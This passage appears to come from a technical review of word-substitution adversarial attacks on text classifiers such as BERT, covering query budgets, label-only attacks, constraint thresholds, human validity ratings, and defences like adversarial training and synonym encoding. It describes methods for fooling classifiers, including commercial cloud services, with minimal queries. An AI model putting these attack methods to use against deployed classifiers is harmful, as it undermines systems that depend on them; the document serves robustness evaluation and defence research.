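Jin and colleagues report the total number of queries TextFooler uses. Ranking takes one query per word, so subtracting the word count from the total gives an estimate of the queries used for substitutions. In the table, the 20-word columns are for MR and the 200-word columns are for IMDB, with the IMDB totals scaled down from an average length of 215 words.

| Queries spent on | BERT, 20 words | BERT, 200 words | Convolutional, 20 words | Convolutional, 200 words |
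|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking | 20 | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Substitutions | 145 | 854 | 102 | 286 |
| Total | 166 | 1,055 | 123 | 487 |

Against BERT, trying substitutions uses more than 80% of the queries at either text length. Against the convolutional network, ranking the words uses 41% of the queries for the longer text, because a few replacements are usually enough to change its prediction.

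Ranking words takes a larger share of the queries when constraints are strict. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler's greedy search used 77 queries per MR sentence with loose constraints and 27 with strict ones. Subtracting 21 queries for the original text and the ranking leaves about 56 for substitutions with loose constraints and 6 with strict ones. Candidates that fail a constraint require no queries, although checking them with a sentence encoder still takes computing time.

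Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, criticise ranking every word as wasteful. *BufferSearch* (2023) still ranks every word but tests fewer substitutions. It tries to replace only a chosen share of the top-ranked words, and it tests only a share of the candidates for each word, using a table of how much each candidate has previously lowered the model's confidence. If the table carries over from one text to the next, later texts benefit from queries made for earlier ones, so a tester should state whether the table was empty at the start.

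Published query counts for the same attack can differ by a factor of two. For TextFooler against BERT on MR, Jin and colleagues report 166 queries, Morris and colleagues report 77, and Guo, Zhong and colleagues (*LBA*, 2026) report 110. The target models, settings and software varied, so a claim that a new attack halves TextFooler's queries requires running both attacks under the same conditions.

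### The cost of failed attacks

Yoo and colleagues average their query counts over successful attacks only. This average can be far below the average over all attacks, because an attack stops early when it succeeds but runs to the end of its search when it fails.

Suppose an attack on 100 texts succeeds on 20 after 30 queries each and fails on the other 80 after 300 each. The average for successful attacks is 30 queries, but the whole test takes 24,600, which is 246 per text and 1,230 per adversarial example found. A tester who planned for 30 queries per text and bought 3,000 would run out after about 12 texts.

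The same average can make a better attack look worse. If a second attack matches the first and also fools 10 of the remaining texts after 400 queries each, its average over successful attacks is 153 queries, compared with 30 for the first. But when queries spent on failed attacks are included, the second attack needs only about 850 queries per adversarial example, compared with 1,230 for the first.

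This may explain a large discrepancy between two of the results above. For the genetic search against BERT on MR, with embedding candidates and tight limits, Yoo and colleagues report 516 queries and Morris and colleagues report 4,432. Nearly nine in ten attacks failed in Morris and colleagues' experiment, and if their average includes those failures, that would explain much of the gap. The constraints also differed, so this is only a likely explanation.

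Reporting success rates at several fixed query budgets avoids the problem, because a failed attack then counts as a failure however many queries it used. The total number of queries over all texts, including those where the attack failed, is also worth reporting.

### Label-only attacks work backwards

Since a single replacement often leaves the label unchanged, most label-only attacks start from a heavily altered text that the model already misclassifies, and then make it more like the original while checking that the label stays wrong. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, which claims to be the first work to explore this setting for text, does so in four steps:

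1. Pick 30% of the positions at random. Replace the words there one by one with random choices from up to 50 neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, keeping the part of speech, until the label changes.
2. Put each original word back on its own. Note which of these changes leave the label wrong, and rank them by the similarity of the resulting text to the original.
3. Restore words in that order, and stop before the restoration that would bring back the correct label.
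4. Improve the remaining replacements with a genetic search that maximises similarity.

Against BERT on IMDB, the altered texts differed from the originals in 20.1% of their words after step 1, 6.0% after step 3 and 3.1% after step 4. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.1%, while TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% and changed 6.1% of the words. Hiding the confidence scores therefore offers little protection against an attacker with enough queries. The paper gives no query counts, but one generation of the genetic search can take up to 1,500 queries, since it has 50 synonyms to test for each of 30 texts.

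*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) limits the attack to 1,000 queries per text. The attack recalculates the similarities after restoring each word, which gives a better order but can take many queries. Restoring n changed words takes about n queries if the first choice works every time and up to n(n + 1)/2 if it never does. Against the convolutional network on IMDB, the random start changed 31% of the words, or about 67 in an average review. Restoring those could take from 67 to 2,278 queries. To avoid the worst case, the attack first removes unnecessary replacements with the older method, which needs at most two queries per changed word.

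After restoring what it can, HQA-Attack looks for closer synonyms for the words that are still different. It tests a few random synonyms of each, estimates from their similarity scores in which direction of the embedding space the text becomes more similar to the original, and picks a synonym in that direction. Most of the improvement, however, comes from restoring words:

| Dataset, convolutional network | Words changed at random start (%) | After restoring, with random synonyms (%) | Full HQA-Attack (%) |
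|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 39.2 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| AG's News | 43.5 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| IMDB | 31.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The attack also worked on commercial services, with 350 queries for each of 100 MR sentences. The successful texts differed from the originals in 7.1% of their words for Google Cloud's language service and 6.2% for Alibaba Cloud's.

The success rate of these attacks is almost useless for comparing their search methods. Liu and colleagues compared four label-only attacks with the same random start, and all four reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.0% on MR and 0.1% on IMDB. Without a minimum similarity, random neighbours from the embeddings are enough to fool BERT on nearly every text. A tester should set a limit on changed words or a minimum similarity in advance, and count only finished texts that meet it as successes.

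### Label-only and score-based budgets

Guo, Zhong and colleagues gave both kinds of attack the same number of queries, counting those for the random start. They used 500 texts from each dataset and set the budgets around TextFooler's average use. These are the success rates against BERT, where all the label-only attacks again share one figure because they share their start:

| Dataset | Queries allowed | TextFooler (%) | Label-only attacks (%) |
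|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 / 100 / 150 | 13.7 / 51.9 / 73.2 | 90.7 / 93.6 / 94.6 |
| AG's News | 100 / 200 / 300 | 16.1 / 36.2 / 55.9 | 78.0 / 86.0 / 87.7 |
| Yelp | 200 / 400 / 600 | 32.2 / 63.0 / 80.1 | 97.1 / 99.4 / 99.6 |
| IMDB | 400 / 700 / 1,000 | 40.3 / 66.0 / 75.0 | 87.3 / 88.8 / 93.3 |

TextFooler's low rate at 50 queries is unsurprising. On a 20-word sentence, it has spent 21 of them before it tries its first replacement.

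The table does not show that an attacker is better off without confidence scores. TextFooler checks the similarity of every text it tries, while the label-only attacks start from any misclassified text and improve it until the query budget runs out. With 50 queries on MR, TextFooler's successful texts differed from the originals in 11.4% of their words, compared with 21.6% to 31.0% for the four older label-only attacks.

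LBA, an attack by Guo, Zhong and colleagues, narrows this gap by selecting which texts to query. It makes a random change at one of the altered positions and scores the result without using the target model. The score combines similarity, the share of changed words, grammar, fluency and how often changes at that position have coincided with a wrong label. LBA queries the model only if the text passes a partly random test based on this score. On MR, it changed 14.0% of the words with 50 queries and 12.1% with 150, compared with 14.9% for TextFooler.

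Small budgets seem to produce many invalid examples. Ten volunteers labelled texts that the label-only attacks produced with the middle budget. On MR, they chose the original label for 62.8% to 70.4% of the texts, depending on the attack. For HQA-Attack, the figure was 65.2%, so its 93.6% success rate would mean about 61 valid examples per hundred sentences. In Liu and colleagues' own evaluation, volunteers chose the original label for 87.4% of HQA-Attack's MR texts. The larger budget of 1,000 queries in that paper's main experiments may explain the difference, although the volunteers and sentences also differed. Neither evaluation included unaltered sentences or TextFooler's texts.

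One MR review praises a film that "manages to escape the shackles of its own clichés". With 100 queries, the label-only attack TextHoaxer turned this into "manages to eloped the cuffed of its singly clichés". LBA changed only one word, replacing "best" with "preferable" elsewhere in the review.

### Transfer between classifiers

An attacker can also avoid querying the target by preparing texts on another model that may also fool the target. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool one model and measured the accuracy of other models on them. The label-only attack with the genetic search was tested the same way. Lower accuracy means that more of the altered reviews also fooled the other models.

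| Texts built against | Tested on | Accuracy on TextFooler's texts (%) | Accuracy on label-only texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | BERT | 90.2 | 84.6 |
| Convolutional | Recurrent | 84.9 | 79.1 |
| Recurrent | BERT | 87.9 | 80.8 |
| Recurrent | Convolutional | 74.9 | 73.6 |
| BERT | Convolutional | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| BERT | Recurrent | 85.1 | 86.9 |

BERT's accuracy was 90.2% on the texts that fooled the convolutional network, close to its 90.9% on unaltered reviews. This is probably because TextFooler stops as soon as its target misclassifies the text. The target gets the final text wrong only by a narrow margin, so another model, which weighs the words differently, may still classify it correctly.

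On IMDB, the texts Jin and colleagues built against the recurrent network lowered the convolutional network's accuracy to 74.9%, while those built against BERT lowered it only to 84.1%. These figures don't support their conclusion that texts built against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best. The label-only paper also claims better transfer than earlier attacks, but this is true only for the four rows with older source models, not for the two with BERT.

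On SNLI, TextFooler's texts transferred much better, leaving other models with accuracies between 49.4% and 67.7%. Loose constraints may explain some of this. When a replacement changes the correct label, as in the earlier example of "kid" and "girl", the test counts every model that gives the new correct label as fooled. High transfer is therefore weak evidence of a shared flaw unless someone has checked the labels.

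Some transfer attacks query the second model. GBDA could try up to 1,000 texts per news item on BERT, while Jin and colleagues tested one finished text per review. A transfer result is therefore hard to interpret unless the report includes the number of texts the attacker could try.

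## Setting the constraints and checking that meaning survives

An attack's constraints determine what counts as a synonym in practice. The usual constraints are a minimum similarity between the old and new words, a minimum similarity between the old and new texts, a grammar check, and a cap on the number of changes. The settings reported in a paper often differ from those in its code, and small differences can change the attack's success rate by tens of percentage points.

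### Word similarity

Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute, while Morris and colleagues, like Chiang and Lee, give 0.5. The TextAttack library uses 0.5 because, according to a comment in its source code, the released code and some test results point to that value. The lower minimum is looser, allowing an angle of up to 60 degrees between the two word vectors instead of 46.

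Morris and colleagues give a minimum cosine of 0.75 for the genetic attack, a value that follows from reading the attack's distance limit of 0.5 as a squared distance.

### Sentence similarity

TextFooler's sentence check has the same coding error as BAE's. According to TextAttack's comments, the original code computed angular similarity as 1 − θ instead of 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians between the two sentence vectors, and required a score of at least 0.5. This allows an angle of up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The equivalent minimum is 1 − 0.5/π = 0.841 on the correct angular scale and 0.878 as cosine similarity, so the same rule may be reported with a threshold of 0.5, 0.841 or 0.878.

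Omitting the division by mistake made the attack stricter. With the division, a minimum of 0.5 would have allowed angles of up to 90 degrees, which would exclude almost nothing.

A larger problem is the text that the encoder compares with. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that TextFooler's check compares each new text with the version just before the latest swap. This is the looser of the two rules in the paper by Jin and colleagues. Hauser and colleagues reran the attack on BERT with the check corrected, and then with higher thresholds. These are the success rates on 1,000 texts per dataset:

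| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | AG's News (%) | Yelp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | – | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Previous version | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Original text | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original text | 22.5 | 42.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original text | 11.6 | 25.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original text | 7.5 | 11.1 |

The check as coded blocked almost nothing. Comparing with the original text instead, at the same thresholds, cut the attack's success rate by 60 percentage points on AG's News and 41 on Yelp.

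Jin and colleagues' results may show the same problem. On SNLI, the altered texts that fooled BERT had an average similarity of 0.45, below the minimum of 0.5 that each step was supposed to meet. An exemption for short texts, like the one in BAE's code, could also explain that figure.

### Grammar and the number of changes

TextFooler has only a part-of-speech filter to keep its output grammatical. Morris and colleagues ran altered texts through LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. People almost never make some of these errors. For example, the article "a" appeared before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts.

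A cap on changes limits how many doubtful replacements one text can contain. Caps are usually percentages, so they allow many more changes in long texts. A cap of 20% allows 4 changes in a 20-word sentence and 43 in a 215-word review. If each replacement independently had a 90% chance of preserving the meaning, all 4 would preserve it in 66% of sentences, but all 43 in only 1% of reviews.

### How people rated the altered texts

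Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings of each. Judges saw both texts with the differences highlighted and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues propose requiring an average of at least 4 ("agree") for an example to count as valid. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

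Surprisingly, the genetic attack scored lower despite its stricter word threshold. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler's sentence encoder helped. Another possible reason is that replacing the same word repeatedly caused the meaning to drift.

Jin and colleagues had reported far better ratings for TextFooler. Their judges compared each altered text with the original and called it similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The scores averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Much of the difference probably comes from asking about similarity, because two texts that share 17 of 20 words look similar even if one of the other three words reverses the meaning.

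Human ratings of whether meaning survives can be unreliable even when the question is worded clearly. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, until the instructions explained that fitting the same context is not enough. Judges also disagreed with one another in the study by Morris and colleagues, where on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer. Such ratings are fairly stable when averaged over a hundred texts, but not for a single text.

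In a separate test of whether the changes were noticeable, judges saw a mix of original and altered MR sentences and tried to identify which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They flagged 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the originals.

### Raising the thresholds

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that would match the ratings. They asked people whether swapping one word for another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, grouped the answers by the words' cosine similarity, and set the minimum similarity between words at 0.9. They then generated examples with minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 at each level. At 0.98, the judges on average agreed that the examples preserved the original meaning.

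They combined these thresholds with LanguageTool and TextFooler's search, and called the result TFAdjusted. The table gives success rates against BERT for TextFooler, TFAdjusted, and versions of TFAdjusted with one constraint removed. The last two rows give the average meaning scores, which the paper reports only for the review datasets.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
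| TextFooler (%) | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| TFAdjusted (%) | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Without the grammar check (%) | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Without the sentence minimum (%) | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Without the word minimum (%) | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
| Meaning score, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning score, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |

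Removing the word minimum raised the success rate the most, by 42 to 73 points, compared with 18 to 31 for the sentence minimum and less than 2 for the grammar check. On IMDB, the attack without a word minimum succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler itself, even with a sentence minimum of 0.98, so a sentence encoder appears to be a poor substitute for a limit on individual words.

Jin and colleagues had run a similar test on the original TextFooler by removing its sentence check. BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR, from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB and from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. The attack's success rate therefore rose by 6.2, 2.6 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively. The check did improve some word choices. In a line about computer-animated faces that are "very expressive", the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction"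 when it was off. But the check hardly affected the success rate, because its threshold was so loose.

The 0.98 threshold should be reported with the encoder used to compute similarity. Morris and colleagues set it with a BERT encoder trained to judge sentence similarity, while Chiang and Lee list TFAdjusted as using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses. The two encoders can score the same pair of texts differently, so a threshold chosen with one may be too strict or too loose for the other.

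### What the filters detect

High similarity thresholds would be enough to preserve meaning if similarity scores separated valid replacements from invalid ones. Chiang and Lee tested this separation on AG's News, using WordNet to determine which words count as synonyms.

The word filter scored 0.627 at telling synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in a wrong one, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It did far better at telling synonyms from random words, scoring at least 0.90, and from antonyms, scoring 0.980, though counter-fitting had already used WordNet's antonyms.

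The filter scored 0.433 at separating synonyms from other forms of the same word, such as "films" for "film", which is worse than guessing. These forms tend to lie closer to the original word than its synonyms do, so raising the minimum similarity removes the synonyms first. In the first TFAdjusted example that Morris and colleagues print, the attack changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's answer went from negative to positive. This is a real error, but the substituted word is a plural rather than a synonym.

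To test the sentence encoder, Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each news item, drawing all the replacements from one category at a time. Even with random common words, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Antonyms and synonyms in the wrong sense scored about as high as synonyms in the right sense. The categories' scores overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

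The score did fall as more words were replaced. Jin and colleagues found the same relation across their datasets and target models, where the share of replaced words accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity on classification and 97% on entailment. They took this as a sign that the share of replaced words and the similarity score are both useful measures of how much a text has changed. But it may instead mean that the encoder's score mostly reflects how many words changed. If so, a minimum sentence similarity works largely as a cap on changes, which would explain why comparing with the original text had such a large effect in Hauser and colleagues' experiment.

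The grammar checker also misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. Morris and colleagues found no grammatical errors in TFAdjusted's outputs, but they counted errors with the same tool that the attack had to satisfy. The errors the tool misses may explain why removing the grammar check made so little difference in their test.

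Chiang and Lee recommend looking up synonyms only for the sense a word has in its sentence, and using encoders trained to detect small differences between sentences, such as DiffCSE. They also advise testing any filter on the kind of damaged text that attacks produce before relying on it.

### The argument that BERT is robust

Hauser and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion from results like these. They ran four attacks from the TextAttack library on BERT and had people judge single replacements instead of whole texts. For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 word pairs, and five workers rated each of 100 replacements shown in an 11-word window. They rated whether the meaning survives on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

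| | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, AG's News (%) | 85.0 | 65.0 | 79.4 | 14.3 |
| Success rate, Yelp (%) | 90.5 | 92.2 | 93.5 | 31.5 |
| Average rating, word pairs alone | 3.88 | 3.83 | 2.27 | 1.64 |
| Average rating, words in context | 3.47 | 2.70 | 2.55 | 1.85 |
| Rated above 5 in context (%) | 24 | 13 | 7 | 3 |

PWWS's ratings fell by more than a point when the judges saw the context, as expected for an attack that draws synonyms from every sense of a word. BAE set by far the highest minimum for sentence similarity of the four attacks but received the worst ratings.

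An altered text usually contains several replacements, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every one of them is. They estimate the share of valid texts as

share valid = Σ p(i) × vⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replaced exactly i words and v is the chance that a single replacement is valid. With TextFooler's v of 0.24, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two has 5.8% and one with three has 1.4%. Averaged over all its successes, about 4% are valid. The figure is slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE, which gives the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

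The formula treats replacements as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, partly because a reader who sees several changes is less likely to accept the whole text. But valid replacements may also cluster, since some texts have many more words with close synonyms than others. Suppose every attack replaced three words and 24% of all replacements were valid. If the valid replacements were scattered at random, 1.4% of texts would be valid, but if they all fell in the same texts, 24% would be. The 4% estimate could therefore be too low.

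Hauser and colleagues' standard is also stricter than the formal one, which requires only that the correct label stay the same. "Second Privy Remit" is a poor substitute for "Second Private Team", but a reader of the whole news item could still tell its topic. Jin and colleagues' judges gave most altered texts the same label as the originals, so the classifier may still be wrong on most of the texts that Hauser and colleagues would reject.

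How much such errors matter depends on what the attack is for. Someone studying how a classifier handles ordinary paraphrases learns little from "Privy Remit". The words that TextFooler put into AG's News items occurred a median of 18 times in the training data, compared with 736 for the words they replaced, so many of BERT's errors show how it handles words that were rare in that data. A spammer, however, can accept clumsy wording. Morris and colleagues mention people who download pirated documents. These people know that someone has altered the file and do not mind as long as the content survives.

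Hauser and colleagues also checked whether each word was relatively more frequent in texts with the correct label than in texts with any other label. In AG's News, this was true of 67% of the original words and 25% of TextFooler's replacements, about the rate expected of random words in a task with four labels. TextFooler seems to work on this dataset mainly by removing words that indicate the correct topic. A classifier that fails for that reason does depend too much on particular words, even if the replacements are poor.

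### What strict filters throw away

There is strong evidence that published success rates exaggerate how often real synonyms fool BERT. However, low success rates under strict filters do not establish that BERT is robust to real synonyms, because the filters discard valid examples along with the bad ones.

Hauser and colleagues object to the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 because they exclude some replacements that people accept. In their ratings, people were more likely to accept a replacement with a higher score on either similarity measure, but they also accepted some that scored well below both thresholds.

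Ten randomly chosen MR sentences that Morris and colleagues print show both effects of stricter constraints. TextFooler fooled BERT on nine of them and TFAdjusted on one. In one of the eight lost successes, TextFooler had changed a review's praise for "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". BERT's switch to negative was reasonable, so excluding the text was right. In another, TextFooler had changed only "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT went from 99.1% confidence in "negative" to 86.6% in "positive". Few readers would see any change of opinion, so this looks like a real error that TFAdjusted missed.

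Filters can also leave an attack with almost no substitutions to try. When Hauser and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.5 in addition to BAE's own constraints, the attack's success rate fell from 14.3% to 0.3% on AG's News and from 31.5% to 0.4% on Yelp. They explain that hardly any word was at once a likely prediction of the language model, close enough in the embeddings and acceptable to the sentence encoder. The classifier was the same in both runs, and a rate of 0.3% is not evidence that it is robust if most texts had no allowed substitutes.

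A failed attack is easier to interpret if the tester reports how many texts had at least one allowed replacement, and how many altered texts the constraints allowed for a typical input. An attack can try every altered text when there are few of them, and a failure then proves that the model is robust within that search space. A greedy search through a large number of altered texts may have missed the combinations that would have succeeded.

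The ablation of TFAdjusted gives another reason for doubt. With a minimum word similarity of 0.9 and the grammar check, but no minimum sentence similarity, the attack still fooled BERT on 45.0% of IMDB reviews and 44.4% of MultiNLI pairs. Since the sentence encoder is bad at telling valid replacements from invalid ones, the texts it excluded probably include many that a reader would accept. Nobody asked people to rate those texts, so their validity is unknown.

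Morris and colleagues conclude only that models are "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks", which is a fair reading of their results. Chiang and Lee leave open whether real synonym attacks could still fool these models. Hauser and colleagues overstate their results in their paper's title. At their intermediate settings, with a word minimum of 0.7 and a sentence minimum of 0.85, the attack still succeeded on 22.5% of news items and 42.6% of Yelp reviews.

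### Recalculating a published success rate

A reader can correct a reported rate in these steps:

1. Convert it to a share of the texts that the model originally classified correctly.
2. Look up the constraints in the code, including the scale of each threshold, the text that the sentence check compares with, and any exemption for short texts.
3. Take a random sample of the successful examples, mix it with unaltered texts, and have people label them without seeing the originals.
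4. Show the same people each altered text beside its original and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. Record the share of texts that pass, because an average score of 4 can hide many texts below 4.
5. Multiply the success rate by the share of valid examples, once for each standard.

The third and fourth steps measure different things. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) likewise propose evaluating label, meaning and readability, because changing a single word can affect any of them.

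TextFooler's result against BERT on SNLI can serve as an example. Out of 1,000 pairs, BERT classified 894 correctly before the attack and 40 after it, so the attack fooled it on 854:

success rate = 854 / 894 = 95.5%

In the human check by Jin and colleagues, 85% of altered pairs kept their label:

valid successes = 0.85 × 854 ≈ 726
valid success rate = 726 / 894 ≈ 81%

The check used 100 pairs, so the 85% has a sampling error of about seven points either way. The corrected rate could be from about 74% to 88%. It could be even higher, because no one measured how often judges disagree about unaltered pairs.

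The correction also counts the 128 invalid successes as failures, though the attack might have found valid texts for some of them if it had continued. An attack stops at the first text that changes the prediction, even if that text is invalid. A tester can check for valid texts by forbidding the rejected replacements and rerunning the attack on those pairs.

Attack success rates are much lower when the substitutions must preserve meaning. If 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid, as Hauser and colleagues estimate, its success rate on AG's News falls from 85.0% to 3.4% (0.85 × 4.0%). TFAdjusted's 7.2% on SNLI is also far below 81%, although its filters only approximate a reader's judgment. The 81% rate includes wrong answers on texts whose label survived, while the two lower rates include only successes that pass a much stricter test of meaning.

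## Training and certifying models against word substitution

When valid substitutions still fool a classifier, the simplest repair is to add the altered texts that fooled it to the training data, with their original labels, and train it again. Published results are mixed on whether this works.

### Retraining on an attack's output

Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's adversarial examples, and its after-attack accuracy on MR rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Alzantot and colleagues saw no gain from adversarial training, although Wang and colleagues write in the FGPM paper that Alzantot's team found a limited one. Morris and colleagues found no significant change in results averaged over five random seeds.

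With a thousand test sentences, a gain of 7.2 points is too large to be sampling error. But models trained from different random starts can also differ in robustness, so we can't tell from one retrained model how much of the gain came from the new examples. Even if they produced all of it, TextFooler still fooled the retrained BERT on about 78% of the sentences the model had classified correctly, assuming that clean accuracy stayed the same.

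An experiment in the synonym-encoding paper by Wang and colleagues suggests one reason for the weak results. They used PWWS to generate adversarial examples amounting to 10% of the training set, added them to it, and retrained four models. The table shows accuracy on AG's News under PWWS. "Old texts" are those that PWWS generated against the original model.

| Model | Original model (%) | Retrained, old texts (%) | Retrained, new attack (%) |
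|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 37.5 | 86.5 | 52.0 |
| LSTM | 30.0 | 86.0 | 56.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 29.0 | 85.5 | 53.5 |
| BERT | 68.0 | 94.5 | 78.0 |

The retrained models classified the old adversarial texts almost as accurately as clean ones, but a new attack found other substitutions that caused errors. Testing a retrained model only on saved adversarial examples would overestimate its accuracy under attack by 16 to 35 percentage points.

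Retraining barely helped the older networks on IMDB's long reviews. The convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS rose from 4.4% to 5.3%, and the LSTM's from 2.2% to 3.6%. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) used the same retraining method, and its convolutional network's accuracy fell from 13.5% to 10.5%. A few thousand examples cover almost none of the possible combinations of substitutions in texts this long.

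Invalid examples may do further harm. Training on TextFooler's "terribly jointed portrayals" with the label "positive" teaches the model to ignore "terribly". Stricter constraints avoid such examples but leave far fewer examples to train on.

### Generating examples during training

FGPM, the fast gradient attack, is quick enough to produce new examples throughout training, and Wang and colleagues built a defence on it called ATFL. For each training text x, ATFL generates an altered text x′ against the model as it stands at that moment, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce

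loss = α × J(x) + (1 − α) × J(x′) + λ × ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖

J is the ordinary training loss, and F gives the model's scores for the labels before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The last term, called logit pairing, penalises any difference between the scores of the two texts. Both α and λ are 0.5. If the loss is 0.2 on the original text and 1.4 on the altered one, and the scores are 1.0 apart, the total loss is 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.3. The model can lower this total by classifying the altered text correctly and by giving both texts the same scores.

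Wang and colleagues also tried TRADES and MMA, two variants of adversarial training that work well for images. Neither improved on plain adversarial training for text.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports results for ATFL on IMDB in a later comparison. Under PWWS attack, a bidirectional LSTM had an accuracy of 0.2% with normal training and 72.2% with ATFL. For convolutional networks, the figures were 0.6% and 63.6%. ATFL lowered clean accuracy by four to five points. The gains under attack are far larger than those from retraining on a fixed set of examples, which supports the argument for generating examples as the model changes.

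### One code for each group of synonyms

The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) removes the differences between synonyms before the classifier sees them. Wang and colleagues build a dictionary that maps every word to a code, which is itself a word:

1. Sort the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent.
2. Take the next word without a code, and find up to 10 neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted GloVe vectors.
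3. If any neighbour already has a code, give the word the code of the closest such neighbour. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
4. Give the same code to all its neighbours that have none yet, and return to step 2.

Suppose "film" comes first and has "movie" as a neighbour. Both get the code "film". If "flick" is a neighbour of "movie" but not of "film", it also gets the code "film". The developer then trains an ordinary classifier on encoded text and encodes every new text the same way. An attacker who changes "movie" to "flick" can't change the prediction, because the classifier receives "film" both times.

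Swapping words within the same group never changes the classifier's input. But two neighbouring words can end up in different groups if each has already taken the code of a more frequent word, and swapping them still changes the input. The order in which words are given codes therefore matters. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the vocabulary, the models became much less robust, though they were still more robust than models trained normally or adversarially.

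On IMDB, BERT with SEM had an accuracy of 89.5% on clean text and 89.3% under each of three attacks, while ordinary BERT fell from 92.3% to between 24.5% and 40.7%. The convolutional network with SEM had an accuracy of 66.4% to 71.8% under the attacks. All the attacks used synonyms drawn from the same kind of vectors as the encoder, which favours the defence. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, a bidirectional LSTM with SEM had an accuracy of 61.9% under PWWS, compared with 76.1% in the original paper.

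Merging synonyms could also erase distinctions that the classifier needs. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG's News items with arbitrary words, and an ordinary convolutional network lost only 2.4% in accuracy. This is weak evidence about sentiment, since the topic of a news item usually survives the loss of a few words. The IMDB results are better evidence, because SEM lowered clean accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.8 points. Nobody has shown the same for entailment, where merging "kid" with "girl" would remove the information that decides the label.

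### Random substitution during training

Wang and Wang's method, Random Substitution Encoding, replaces randomly chosen words with randomly chosen synonyms, without using an attack or a fixed code. Each time a text comes up in training, the method picks a substitution rate between a minimum and a maximum and replaces that share of the words. The model trains on the altered text instead of the original for that round, so the training set stays the same size, but the model sees many versions of each text over many rounds. The method also makes random substitutions in every text before the finished model classifies it.

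These are the accuracies under PWWS on 1,000 texts per dataset:

| Dataset | LSTM, normal / random (%) | Bidirectional LSTM, normal / random (%) | Convolutional, normal / random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 26.3 / 82.2 | 27.3 / 79.3 | 13.5 / 81.2 |
| AG's News | 63.0 / 84.2 | 70.4 / 88.3 | 67.5 / 89.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 29.1 / 64.3 | 26.3 / 64.6 | 28.8 / 62.6 |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than three points. The training probably explains part of the improvement, but the randomness at test time may also contribute, because it makes the scores available to the attack noisy, as dropout did in Lei and colleagues' experiment. An attacker could average the scores from several queries for each text, and a tester should do the same before crediting the model with the full gain.

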